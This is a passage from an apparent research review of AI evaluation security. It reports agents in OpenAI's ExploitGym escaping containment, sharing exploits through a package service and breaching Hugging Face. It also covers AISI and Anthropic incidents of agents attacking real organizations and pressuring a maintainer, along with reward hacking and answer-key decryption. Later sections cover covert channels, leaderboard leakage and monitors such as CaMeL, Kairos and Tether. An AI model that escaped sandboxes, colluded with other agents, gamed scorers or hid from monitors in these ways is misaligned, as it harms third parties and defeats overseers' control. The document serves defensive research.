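The agents had been using the package service in unintended ways for months. On May 12, during training, an agent that couldn't open a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. By late May, agents were using the service to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
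| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
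| July 4–5 | The package service failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and blocked the known flaws |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts connected to the package service | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

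OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of them.

OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it hadn't run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The software would probably give less warning of a new kind of incident, because OpenAI improved its detection of these particular behaviors after studying this incident.

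OpenAI immediately removed the package service from the environment where agents run and cut back outside connections. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its longer-term plan includes running untrusted code in virtual machines, adding two independent layers of network controls, restricting or replacing shared services, and regularly using its own models to attack its defenses.

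OpenAI now also requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After an alert of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In training, OpenAI plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.

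Anderson wanted one mechanism small enough to analyze completely, whereas OpenAI assumes any control may fail and relies on an attacker having to defeat several. This works only if breaching one control doesn't help an attacker defeat the others, but on July 19, agents that had broken into OpenAI's cluster read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The plan is mostly about containment and monitoring. OpenAI mentions scorers mainly as something models should learn not to exploit.

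### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer, but neither reported an attack on a scorer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers tests in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access to download tools, so they didn't have to escape. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

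In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had used the package service in much the same way.

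After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behavior. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models were looking for flags and mostly took the real systems for part of a simulation. They didn't try to change how they were scored, so this was only a containment failure.

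Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued, while a newer research model stopped after seeing signs that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, which were not a controlled comparison. In late August, Anthropic was still studying both its own incidents and AISI's, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, but doesn't mention a scorer.

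### Whether better security is enough

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees these incidents mainly as containment failures. He argues in *The follow-up to the Hugging Face breach is a disclosure from Anthropic* that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic likewise calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

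In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the OpenAI incident, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will keep looking for holes. Cotra wants developers, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

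McKerchar's view fits much of what went wrong at OpenAI. Shared credentials, a service every agent could write to, and an alert that didn't stop the evaluation are ordinary security failures. But good practice can't fix a flaw nobody knows about, and when OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, the agents soon got out through others. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing with benchmarks, where repairs usually failed if the agent still controlled the source of the scorer's input. The incident is strong evidence against relying on patches. It doesn't test a design that separates agents from the scorer and from each other, because OpenAI's agents shared a service and could access some of the scoring.

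Evidence also supports Cotra's concern about motives. OpenAI found that one agent in training, whose task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original, had broken into the environment that held the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the break-in. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Weak containment in training can therefore help give agents a motive to break out later, so even developers who agree with Cotra have a reason to protect rewards.

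OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that instructions can also help. When its models ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. But a system prompt can't block an action as a reference monitor can, and even a low rate of attacks may be too high when agents can share what they find. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attackers, and on July 11 one agent's discovery of a way into Hugging Face was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

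## Side channels and the information that scores give away

OpenAI let its agents install packages, and the agents used that permission to exchange messages. An access check can be correct for every file on a machine and still let information through. Programs on the same machine share resources that no access matrix lists, such as processor time. An evaluation must also deliberately let some information leave the protected side, because it would be useless if it never reported a score.

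### Legitimate, storage and covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, lists three kinds of channel through which a confined program, the service, could leak its customer's data to the program's owner:

- **Storage channels** are anything the system stores that the service can write and an outside program can read. Files are the obvious case. A less obvious one is a file lock, because an outside program can find out whether a file is in use.
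- **Legitimate channels** carry output that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner has to receive a copy, so the service could encode some of the customer's data in the amount.
- **Covert channels** aren't meant for communication at all. The service can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can notice its own speed changing.

In the 40-test example, the repaired program could write the hidden tests' inputs to a file that the agent's next attempt can read. That file would be a storage channel. The score is a legitimate channel, and the time the tests take could be a covert channel.

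Later writers use "covert" more broadly to include hidden storage channels, and they distinguish covert channels from side channels by whether the sender cooperates. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, describe the sender in a side channel as an unwitting victim that leaks information through its normal operation. A scorer could leak the tests only unwittingly, whereas a program that the agent wrote could send information deliberately. Covert channels are the worst case because cooperation makes a channel faster.

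Lampson thought that finding all the storage channels was the hard part, and that fairly straightforward techniques could then block them. For the other two kinds, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the service sends. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list. To control the load on the machine, the operating system would have to make the service follow a fixed pattern, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. Adding random noise isn't enough, because a suitable code can get a message through however small the service's effect is, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson expected full enforcement to take a lot of resources, and suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could use fewer by limiting how much each channel can carry.

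### How much leakage designers accept

Most designers chose the less demanding alternative. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 paper in which Steven Lipner concluded that closing the covert channels would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". Each program would need an artificial clock that depended only on its own activity, and even that might fail because users can tell the time outside the system.

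The US Department of Defense (1985) put numbers on acceptable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* contains these thresholds:

| Capacity of the channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High; a system with such a channel shouldn't be called secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
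| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel, where possible |

The upper figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The department didn't ask developers to close every channel, because many slow ones are built deeply into a system's design and narrowing them also slows the system for legitimate users. Recording their use slows it much less. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, which would make it hard for developers to know when they had finished.

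These thresholds are too generous for an evaluation, because a rate that reveals very little of a large archive of classified documents can reveal an entire answer key. If the answer to each of the 40 hidden tests is a 32-bit number, the answers total 1,280 bits, and a channel that carries 1 bit per second could leak them all in about 21 minutes.

### Time protection on seL4

The seL4 confidentiality proof rules out storage channels through state that the kernel manages, but it does not cover timing channels. The hardest timing channels to close come from parts of the processor that exist only to make it faster. One such part is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When two programs take turns on a processor, the first pushes some of the second's data out of the cache. The second then runs slightly slower, in a pattern that depends on what the first did.

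Time protection is a set of changes to the kernel that are meant to prevent this. Ge and colleagues built it into an experimental version of seL4, which groups programs into domains and separates the domains in five ways:

1. When the processor switches to another domain, the kernel resets the small caches and similar components inside the processor core.
2. The kernel divides the larger caches between domains by controlling which areas of memory each domain receives.
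3. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because a shared kernel also leaves traces in the cache.
4. The domains still share a little kernel data, which the kernel loads in the same way at every switch.
5. Resetting a cache takes longer when it holds more unsaved data, so the kernel always waits for the longest time a reset could take. It also keeps one domain's devices from interrupting another.

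Ge and colleagues then had one program send signals to another and calculated how much the receiver could learn from each signal, in thousandths of a bit. Because noise alone produces a small positive figure, they also calculated the highest value that would be consistent with no leak. These are four of their results for an Intel processor:

| Source of the leak | Unprotected | With time protection | Consistent with no leak up to |
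|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The researchers treat any measurement below 1 as a closed or negligible channel. The shared kernel originally leaked 395 bits per second, well into the Orange Book's "high" range. At the same signaling rate, the remaining leak would be about 0.3 bits per second. The level 2 cache still leaked noticeably, probably because of a component that guesses which data a program will need next. Switching that component off reduced the measured leak from 50.5 to 6.4. On an Arm processor, time protection effectively closed all the channels of this kind that they tested.

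The protection slowed programs only a little. With half the cache, most test programs ran less than 1% slower on the Arm processor and less than 2% slower on the Intel one, though one program on Arm ran 6.5% slower. In a test of the complete mechanism on Intel, with a hostile program sharing the core, one program ran 0.1% slower and another 5.5% slower. One program on Arm ran 2% faster, because the hostile program could no longer push its data out of the cache.

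The larger drawback is that programs can share less. Two domains can't use the same physical memory, even for a read-only library, because reading it leaves traces in the cache. Giving every program under test read-only access to one library would be safe against tampering, but it would open a timing channel. To confine a hostile program, the system must also run only one domain at a time across all its cores, since time protection doesn't cover the shared connection to memory.

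The other obstacle is hardware, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, states in *Time Protection* can't yet support complete protection. The Intel processor that Ge and colleagues used had no instruction for resetting only the level 1 caches, so they imitated a reset by filling those caches with other data. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, lists three missing features: a way to reset everything inside the core, a way to wait until a fixed time, and larger caches that the kernel can divide flexibly and reset one part at a time. An experimental processor design called Cheshire now has all three.

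Adding some of this support to an existing design can add little overhead. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) added a single instruction to a commercial processor core whose design is public. Combined with instructions the core already had, it closed the three channels they measured inside the core. It slowed programs by 1.0% on average and did not notably change the chip's size. The core is a complex, high-performance type, but they tested it on a reprogrammable chip running at 50 megahertz, a small fraction of a server's speed.

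A proof would give more assurance than measurements, which cover only the channels someone thought to test. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, found a way to reason about timing without predicting exact times. They list every memory address the kernel might access on behalf of a domain and require each one to lie within that domain's share. If the hardware also meets their specification, another domain's timing can't depend on those accesses. The work covers a single core and domains that don't communicate. It leaves out physical effects, such as heat and power use, and programs whose running time depends on a secret.

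An evaluation doesn't meet the no-communication condition, because the agent's work has to reach the scorer. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) reports tests of ways to pass data between protected domains. Copying the data closed the channels but added roughly 19–34% overhead per page of memory. The proof for seL4 itself was still unfinished in September 2026.

Harness developers can protect hidden tests more simply by stopping the agent before adding the tests, as *AppSci-Bench* does, so that the agent isn't running while they are present. The program the agent wrote still runs alongside the tests, but if the harness destroys that environment afterwards, the program can pass on what it learned only through the results.

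### The score as an information channel

Every evaluation deliberately releases information through its results, which resemble the bill in Lampson's example. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form could reduce the information it carries to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take far-reaching measures. Restricting the form of scores likewise limits the information they give away.

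Suppose a benchmark reports scores from 0.000 to 1.000 in steps of 0.001. There are 1,001 possible scores, so each score carries at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits. After 100 submissions, the agent has received at most about 1,000 bits about the hidden tests. If the benchmark returns only pass or fail, each result carries at most 1 bit, and the total is at most 100 bits.

The number of possible replies limits how much an agent can learn from each submission, regardless of how informative the replies look. A score based on 40 equally weighted tests has 41 possible values and carries at most 5.4 bits. If the harness also reports which tests failed, the limit rises to 40 bits per submission, and a full log of the test run can carry far more. An agent that gets the same score every time learns much less than these limits allow.

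The agent can benefit without reconstructing the tests by keeping whatever changes raise the score, including changes that help only on these particular tests by chance. The score then overstates how well the solution would do on new tests, even though nobody has tampered with the scorer. Statisticians call this overfitting. It can happen without any intent to cheat, and people have long done it in machine-learning competitions.

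Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how the bound on the risk of a misleading score grows with the number of bits an agent receives. An agent that has received *k* bits has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of replies, so there are at most 2ᵏ final solutions it could have reached. If the chance of a misleading score is at most β for any solution fixed in advance, it is at most 2ᵏβ for the solution the agent submits.

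For a solution fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives β = 2e^(−2*n*ε²), where *n* is the number of randomly chosen test cases and ε is the error to avoid. Suppose an evaluator wants the final score to be within 0.05 of the true pass rate with 95% confidence:

| Feedback before the final submission | Test cases that guarantee this accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 740 |
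| 100 results of pass or fail | About 14,600 |
| 100 scores with three decimals | About 139,000 |

Fewer cases may be enough in practice, because the calculation allows for an agent that exploits every bit perfectly. But 40 tests are too few for such a guarantee, so the developers of a task that size would do better to keep a second set of tests and use it only once, at the end. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, does this by computing its public leaderboard from one part of the test data and the final ranking from another.

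### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Kaggle also limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precise the public scores are. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a method with a stronger guarantee, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best:

1. The organizer chooses a step size, for example 0.05.
2. The scorer computes the score of each new submission but doesn't release it yet.
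3. If the new score beats the best reported so far by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

If an agent's first submission passes 28 of the 40 tests, the agent sees a score of 0.70. If its next submission passes 29, it still sees 0.70 and can't tell whether the change helped slightly or did harm. If a third passes 32, it sees 0.80.

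The leaderboard can rise only about 20 times with this step size, so most replies repeat the previous one and reveal little. Blum and Hardt's proof counts the bits needed to write down everything the leaderboard has revealed. With step η and *t* submissions, (1/η + 2) log₂(4*t*/η) bits are enough. The table compares this limit with simpler kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Limit after 100 submissions | Limit after 10,000 submissions |
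|---|---|---|
| Score with three decimals | 997 bits | 99,672 bits |
| Pass or fail | 100 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Ladder with a step of 0.05 | 285 bits | 431 bits |

Pass or fail reveals less at first, but the Ladder is much better for an agent that can submit thousands of times.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with *k* submissions, *n* test cases and a suitable step, the reported best score very likely differs from the true one by at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The error of Kaggle's method can grow with √*k*. With 10,000 test cases, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 10%. No method can do better than about (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2), so there is some room for improvement.

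Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. When they deliberately tried to inflate the scores, Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards didn't differ significantly.

The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Agents that share their results, as OpenAI's did, would be like one participant with hundreds of accounts. The Ladder is also poorly suited to training, where the reward channel has to distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when none sets a record.

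Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout method, Thresholdout, is for analysts who have their own training data. A holdout is test data kept apart to check results. The analyst never sees it and can only ask whether a result from the training data holds up on it. If the results on the two datasets roughly agree, the analyst receives only that confirmation, which is a single bit. If they don't, the analyst has overfitted and receives a figure with random noise added. The noise limits how much any one test case can influence the reply, an idea from the field of differential privacy.

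The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. Honest work therefore uses up very little of the holdout. A second method, SparseValidate, allows any yes-or-no question about the holdout but relies on most answers being as expected.

In the 40-test example, a harness could give the agent some visible tests and confirm only that its results on them carry over to the hidden ones. But the guarantees for both Thresholdout and the Ladder assume that the test cases are drawn independently and at random from one source, whereas programmers usually choose tests by hand, each to check something different. The methods also protect only the accuracy of the score. If every test that could be drawn would accept a program with a disabled assertion, the agent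 can game the tests by disabling the assertion and still receive an accurate score.

### What a refusal reveals

Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that when a monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent may still learn something from the refusal, for example that a record exists and that someone considers it sensitive. One refusal reveals little, but a series can show what a system protects. Chinaei also cites evidence that leading models can infer the presence of a hidden monitor just from having their actions blocked.

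Monitors that track where data goes miss this, because a blocked action returns no data to track. Chinaei's monitor adds each refusal to its record and treats the agent's next action as possibly influenced by it. In a small test, it blocked all three attacks, while a simpler tracker blocked none. Each check took less than a millisecond. Three attacks are too few to show how well the monitor works in general. It can also flag a harmless action just because it follows a refusal, and Chinaei doesn't claim that it covers timing channels.

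Refusals can leak information, which is another reason for a harness to start agents with references only to what they need. An agent without a reference to the hidden tests can't ask for them, so it gets no refusal to learn from. With an access list, the agent can name a file and learn from the reply whether it exists, unless the system gives the same reply for forbidden and nonexistent files.

### Answers that come from outside the machine

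All of these channels start from a secret inside the evaluation, but an agent may also have seen the answers in its training data or find them on the internet. In March 2026, Anthropic described a case involving its model Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a public benchmark of questions that require searching the web. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an incident database entry whose summary is AI-generated, the model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key.

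The encryption didn't keep the answers from an agent that worked out which benchmark it was taking. Anthropic couldn't cut off internet access because the tasks require it. It kept a list of pages to block, but the answers may also be on pages not on the list.

The effect on the model's scores was small. In corrections to the model's system card, Anthropic reports that an improved detection method found unintended solutions that the original method had missed. It found three in the best single-agent run, and counting them as wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found 11 in a run with several agents working together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent that uses a leaked answer may therefore still be able to solve the problem without it.

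An evaluator can keep tasks private so that there are no published answers to memorize or find, but it is harder to stop an agent from recognizing that it is being tested. The wording, an artificial setting or a familiar format may reveal that a task is a test, and a monitor can't hide these cues because the agent has to read the task to do it.

Recognizing a test can change what an agent attempts. OpenAI's agents, for example, spent days on a check they expected because they had read the ExploitGym paper. Recognition can also make a result a poor guide to behavior elsewhere, as when GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote code in the style users preferred. But an agent can recognize a test and still do the work honestly, so recognition alone doesn't make a score false.

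### Leaks that raise a score and leaks that expose the scorer

Most leaks help an agent earn a higher score from an intact scorer. Some also help it tamper, and the damage depends on what the agent learns:

| What leaks | What the agent can do with it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | Submit them as its own work | New tests |
| Many precise scores | Fit its work to the hidden tests | Fewer or coarser scores |
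| The scorer's code | Look for weak tests and for flaws that allow tampering | Removing the flaws |
| A password or signing key | Act with the harness's authority | Keeping the key on a machine the agent never uses |

Knowing the answers doesn't give an agent permission to change the tests or the score, so the gaps in time protection matter much less for tampering than for answer leakage.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with separated scorers, reading the scorer's code gave Claude Opus 5 no new access, but it showed which permitted submissions would produce a false score. Hiding the code would have made the scorer's flaws harder to find but would not have fixed them. SplitBench relies less on secrecy because it only needs to hide the expected answers.

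Keys and passwords are the exception, because anyone who learns one gains its authority. They are also short. At 1 bit per second, the rate below which the Orange Book accepts channels in most settings, a 256-bit key would leak in under five minutes. Ge and colleagues reproduced a known attack in which one program recovered another's decryption key by observing the cache the two programs shared, and dividing the cache stopped the attack. In Ghosh's design, where the score depends on a signed record, an agent that learned the signing key could forge the record without write access to it.

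## What mediation costs in speed, usable tasks and effort

Checking every action an agent takes slows it down, usually by very little. The larger drawbacks are that the agent can no longer do some legitimate tasks, some tests no longer resemble real work, and the rules take effort to write.

Most measurements of how mediation affects speed, usable tasks and effort come from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. An agent that follows these instructions is a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. The agent may be honest, so the security results apply only partly to an agent that tampers with its own score.

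### Tasks lost by planning in advance

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside data. It writes a complete program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, such as summarizing a document, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
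3. The interpreter records where each value came from and can check every tool call against a security policy. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

Text in a document can affect the summary and which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't write. CaMeL also attaches "capabilities" to data, by which it means labels used by its policies, not references that give a program access to an object.

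The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan after seeing the data. An engineer repairing the program in the 40-test example would read an error message and then decide which file to open. Under CaMeL, the planner would have to allow for that decision before anyone had opened a file.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop in task success on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and no attack under way, success fell from 82.7% without protection to 38.0% with CaMeL. With Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, it fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. The tests had no user to approve actions that CaMeL's policies blocked, so some of these failures might not occur with a user present.

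Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss on AssetOpsBench, where several agents work together on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so none of this loss came from blocked actions. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

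Desktop software is harder to plan for because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a branch for each situation it expected, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the protected agent kept 57% of the unprotected agent's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% when only the first attempt counted.

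### Why a command is hard to judge before it runs

A tool called "send email" has a clear meaning, so a monitor can decide in advance whether to allow it. But coding agents mostly use a shell, where one short command can start a script that reads, writes and connects to many things. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second leaks the inventory. The monitor can't safely run a command to see what it does, because the data may have left the machine by then.

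A monitor that has to decide at once will therefore make mistakes. If it is strict, it refuses good work, and if it is loose, it lets bad actions through. Hempel and colleagues measured this with their own system, Kairos, by comparing its normal version with one that refuses every action its policy can't vouch for:

| Protection on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
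|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Kairos, refusing doubtful actions | 42.7% | No measurable difference from normal Kairos |
| Kairos, holding doubtful actions | 85.1% | 2.7% |

Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine, and file changes and network requests have to pass through a monitor outside it. A policy lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor releases what the policy supports, refuses what it forbids and holds everything else. A held file change goes into a copy that only the agent sees, and some held requests get a stand-in reply. The agent keeps working, and a separate language model or a person decides later whether to allow the action, when there is more evidence but before the action becomes permanent.

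Suppose an online guide contains instructions for the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so blocking them would often break honest work. Kairos instead holds the change. When the agent saves its code, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, which the policy forbids. That attempt is a good reason for the reviewing model to discard the script. Ligatti and colleagues analyzed this kind of monitor, which can suppress an action and insert it later.

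In the honest runs, the policy released 83% of actions by itself, and the reviewing model wrongly refused only one of the rest. Completed tasks rose slightly, from 82.7% to 85.1%, but this isn't evidence of an improvement because Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. AgentDojo's simulated tools have named operations and destinations, which made the policy easier to apply. At its real boundary, Kairos sees only file operations and network requests, so it may have to hold more actions.

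Holding actions also lowers success rates more as tasks get longer. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks with attacks under way, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Some actions can't be held. If the agent needs the contents of a web page, the monitor has to decide before the request goes out.

Tether first runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, where it records the command's requests to the kernel and holds its network traffic. It uses these records to work out which of 11 basic actions took place, such as reading, copying or uploading, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits every action that took place. Labels follow the data from file to file, so Tether would allow the first upload of the status report and block the second, however many intermediate copies the agent had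 made.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean so they could run the same definition as a monitor and prove properties of it. They proved that seven properties of the policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that data labeled secret never leaves the local machine or its local network. The proofs don't cover the step that infers basic actions from the kernel's records. They tested that step with generated workflows and with an agent told to get past the monitor, and fixed the gaps they found. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

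They then replayed recorded runs of software and system administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7% of the 1,590 honest ones. Of the 74 honest runs it blocked:

- 50 edited protected system files, for example while installing a package.
- 17 read files marked as sensitive or secret, often because a search covered the whole disk.
- 7 contacted a host that the task hadn't declared.

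The rate could be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. They also left out runs with actions that Tether can't yet model. But a live agent might have found a permitted way to finish after being blocked.

For comparison, Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review commands, received the same policy. It blocked slightly fewer honest runs (3.5%) but missed 10.8% of the harmful ones. It didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line doesn't show what a script does.

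### Pauses and timeouts in agent frameworks

Holding back an action is useful only if related actions wait too. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch of work that had asked for approval. An action running in parallel went ahead, so a person who clicked "reject" could be too late to stop that action.

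Khan also found that some frameworks repeated a completed action after a pause, and that in others, actions took effect after a reported cancellation or timeout. When live models ran tasks in unmodified frameworks, actions took effect despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem didn't appear on ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

These gaps matter for scoring because a harness may start its tests when the framework reports a timeout, even though one of the agent's tools is still changing files. *AppSci-Bench* avoids relying on the framework by halting the agent's container before running the tests. Khan's repair is a separate gate that every outside action must pass. It refused no legitimate changes on the customer-service tasks, but it cannot control actions that bypass it.

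### Running time

Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, and Khan's gate adds about 1 millisecond to each change. A language model takes much longer to choose its next action, so these delays rarely matter. They could matter in large builds. A build that performed 100,000 file operations one after another in the folder Kairos monitors would take just over three minutes longer.

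Locking the scorer made episodes 25–31% slower in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment. Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether, but they report that recording system calls slowed their experiments and suggest replacing the tracing tool with a faster one.

Using additional models adds more overhead than checking actions does. On honest runs, Kairos uses 17.7% more tokens (the units of text that models process), and all the extra tokens go to reviewing held actions. According to Hempel and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

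Token use also depends heavily on how often the planner runs. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL plans once and uses 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. They also tested Fides, a design that consults the planner at every step with the full history. It solved about as many tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

### The work of writing policies

Tether's policy has 24 rules, plus long lists of paths and exceptions. The rules are the same for every task, but someone has to specify which files are sensitive and which hosts each task may contact. Sistla and colleagues compare this with SELinux, a Linux access-control system for which the security community took around five years to develop practical policies.

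Language models can help write and verify a policy. Sistla and colleagues used them to propose and refine the policy and to search for the proofs, which Lean then checked. The original correctness proof for seL4 took 11 person-years, though it covered a whole kernel rather than a list of rules.

A larger problem is that the right policy depends on the task. In older work on integrity, programmers listed the exceptions where untrusted input may influence trusted output. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, points out that a model chooses an agent's behavior separately for each task, so someone would have to write new exceptions each time. CaMeL needs a different kind of preparation, which developers have to do only once for each set of tools. Its planner has to know the format of a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the format to every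 tool's description.

Mistakes in a policy are also harder to notice in an evaluation than in daily use. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on users to complain about rules that are too strict, but in an automated benchmark such rules may go unreported. An honest agent that the policy blocks gets a low score, which looks like a lack of ability unless someone reads the log.

### Sealed tests and realistic tests

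The simplest way for evaluators to avoid difficult policy decisions is to turn off the features that require them, such as package installation, web access and long-lived processes, but these are all part of ordinary programming.

If an agent can't install packages, a test can't measure whether it can choose a suitable library or resolve version conflicts. The evaluator can install the packages beforehand, but that does part of the job for the agent. Allowing installation also has risks, as OpenAI found when its agents used a shared package service to reach the internet.

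Ghosh's signed environments cut off the web. This removes one source of leaked answers, but also the documentation and discussions that engineers rely on. An agent that does badly in such a test may still do well at work, where it can look things up.

Tether can't follow long-lived processes, such as web servers, databases and scheduled jobs, once the command that started them has finished, and it doesn't yet model what happens inside a database. Sistla and colleagues therefore tested a stricter policy that blocks both kinds of activity. It would have intervened in 36.3% of the runs they analyzed outside Tether's normal scope on one benchmark, and in 71.5% on LinuxArena, which imitates servers running several services. A ban this broad would exclude much of the work that LinuxArena is meant to represent.

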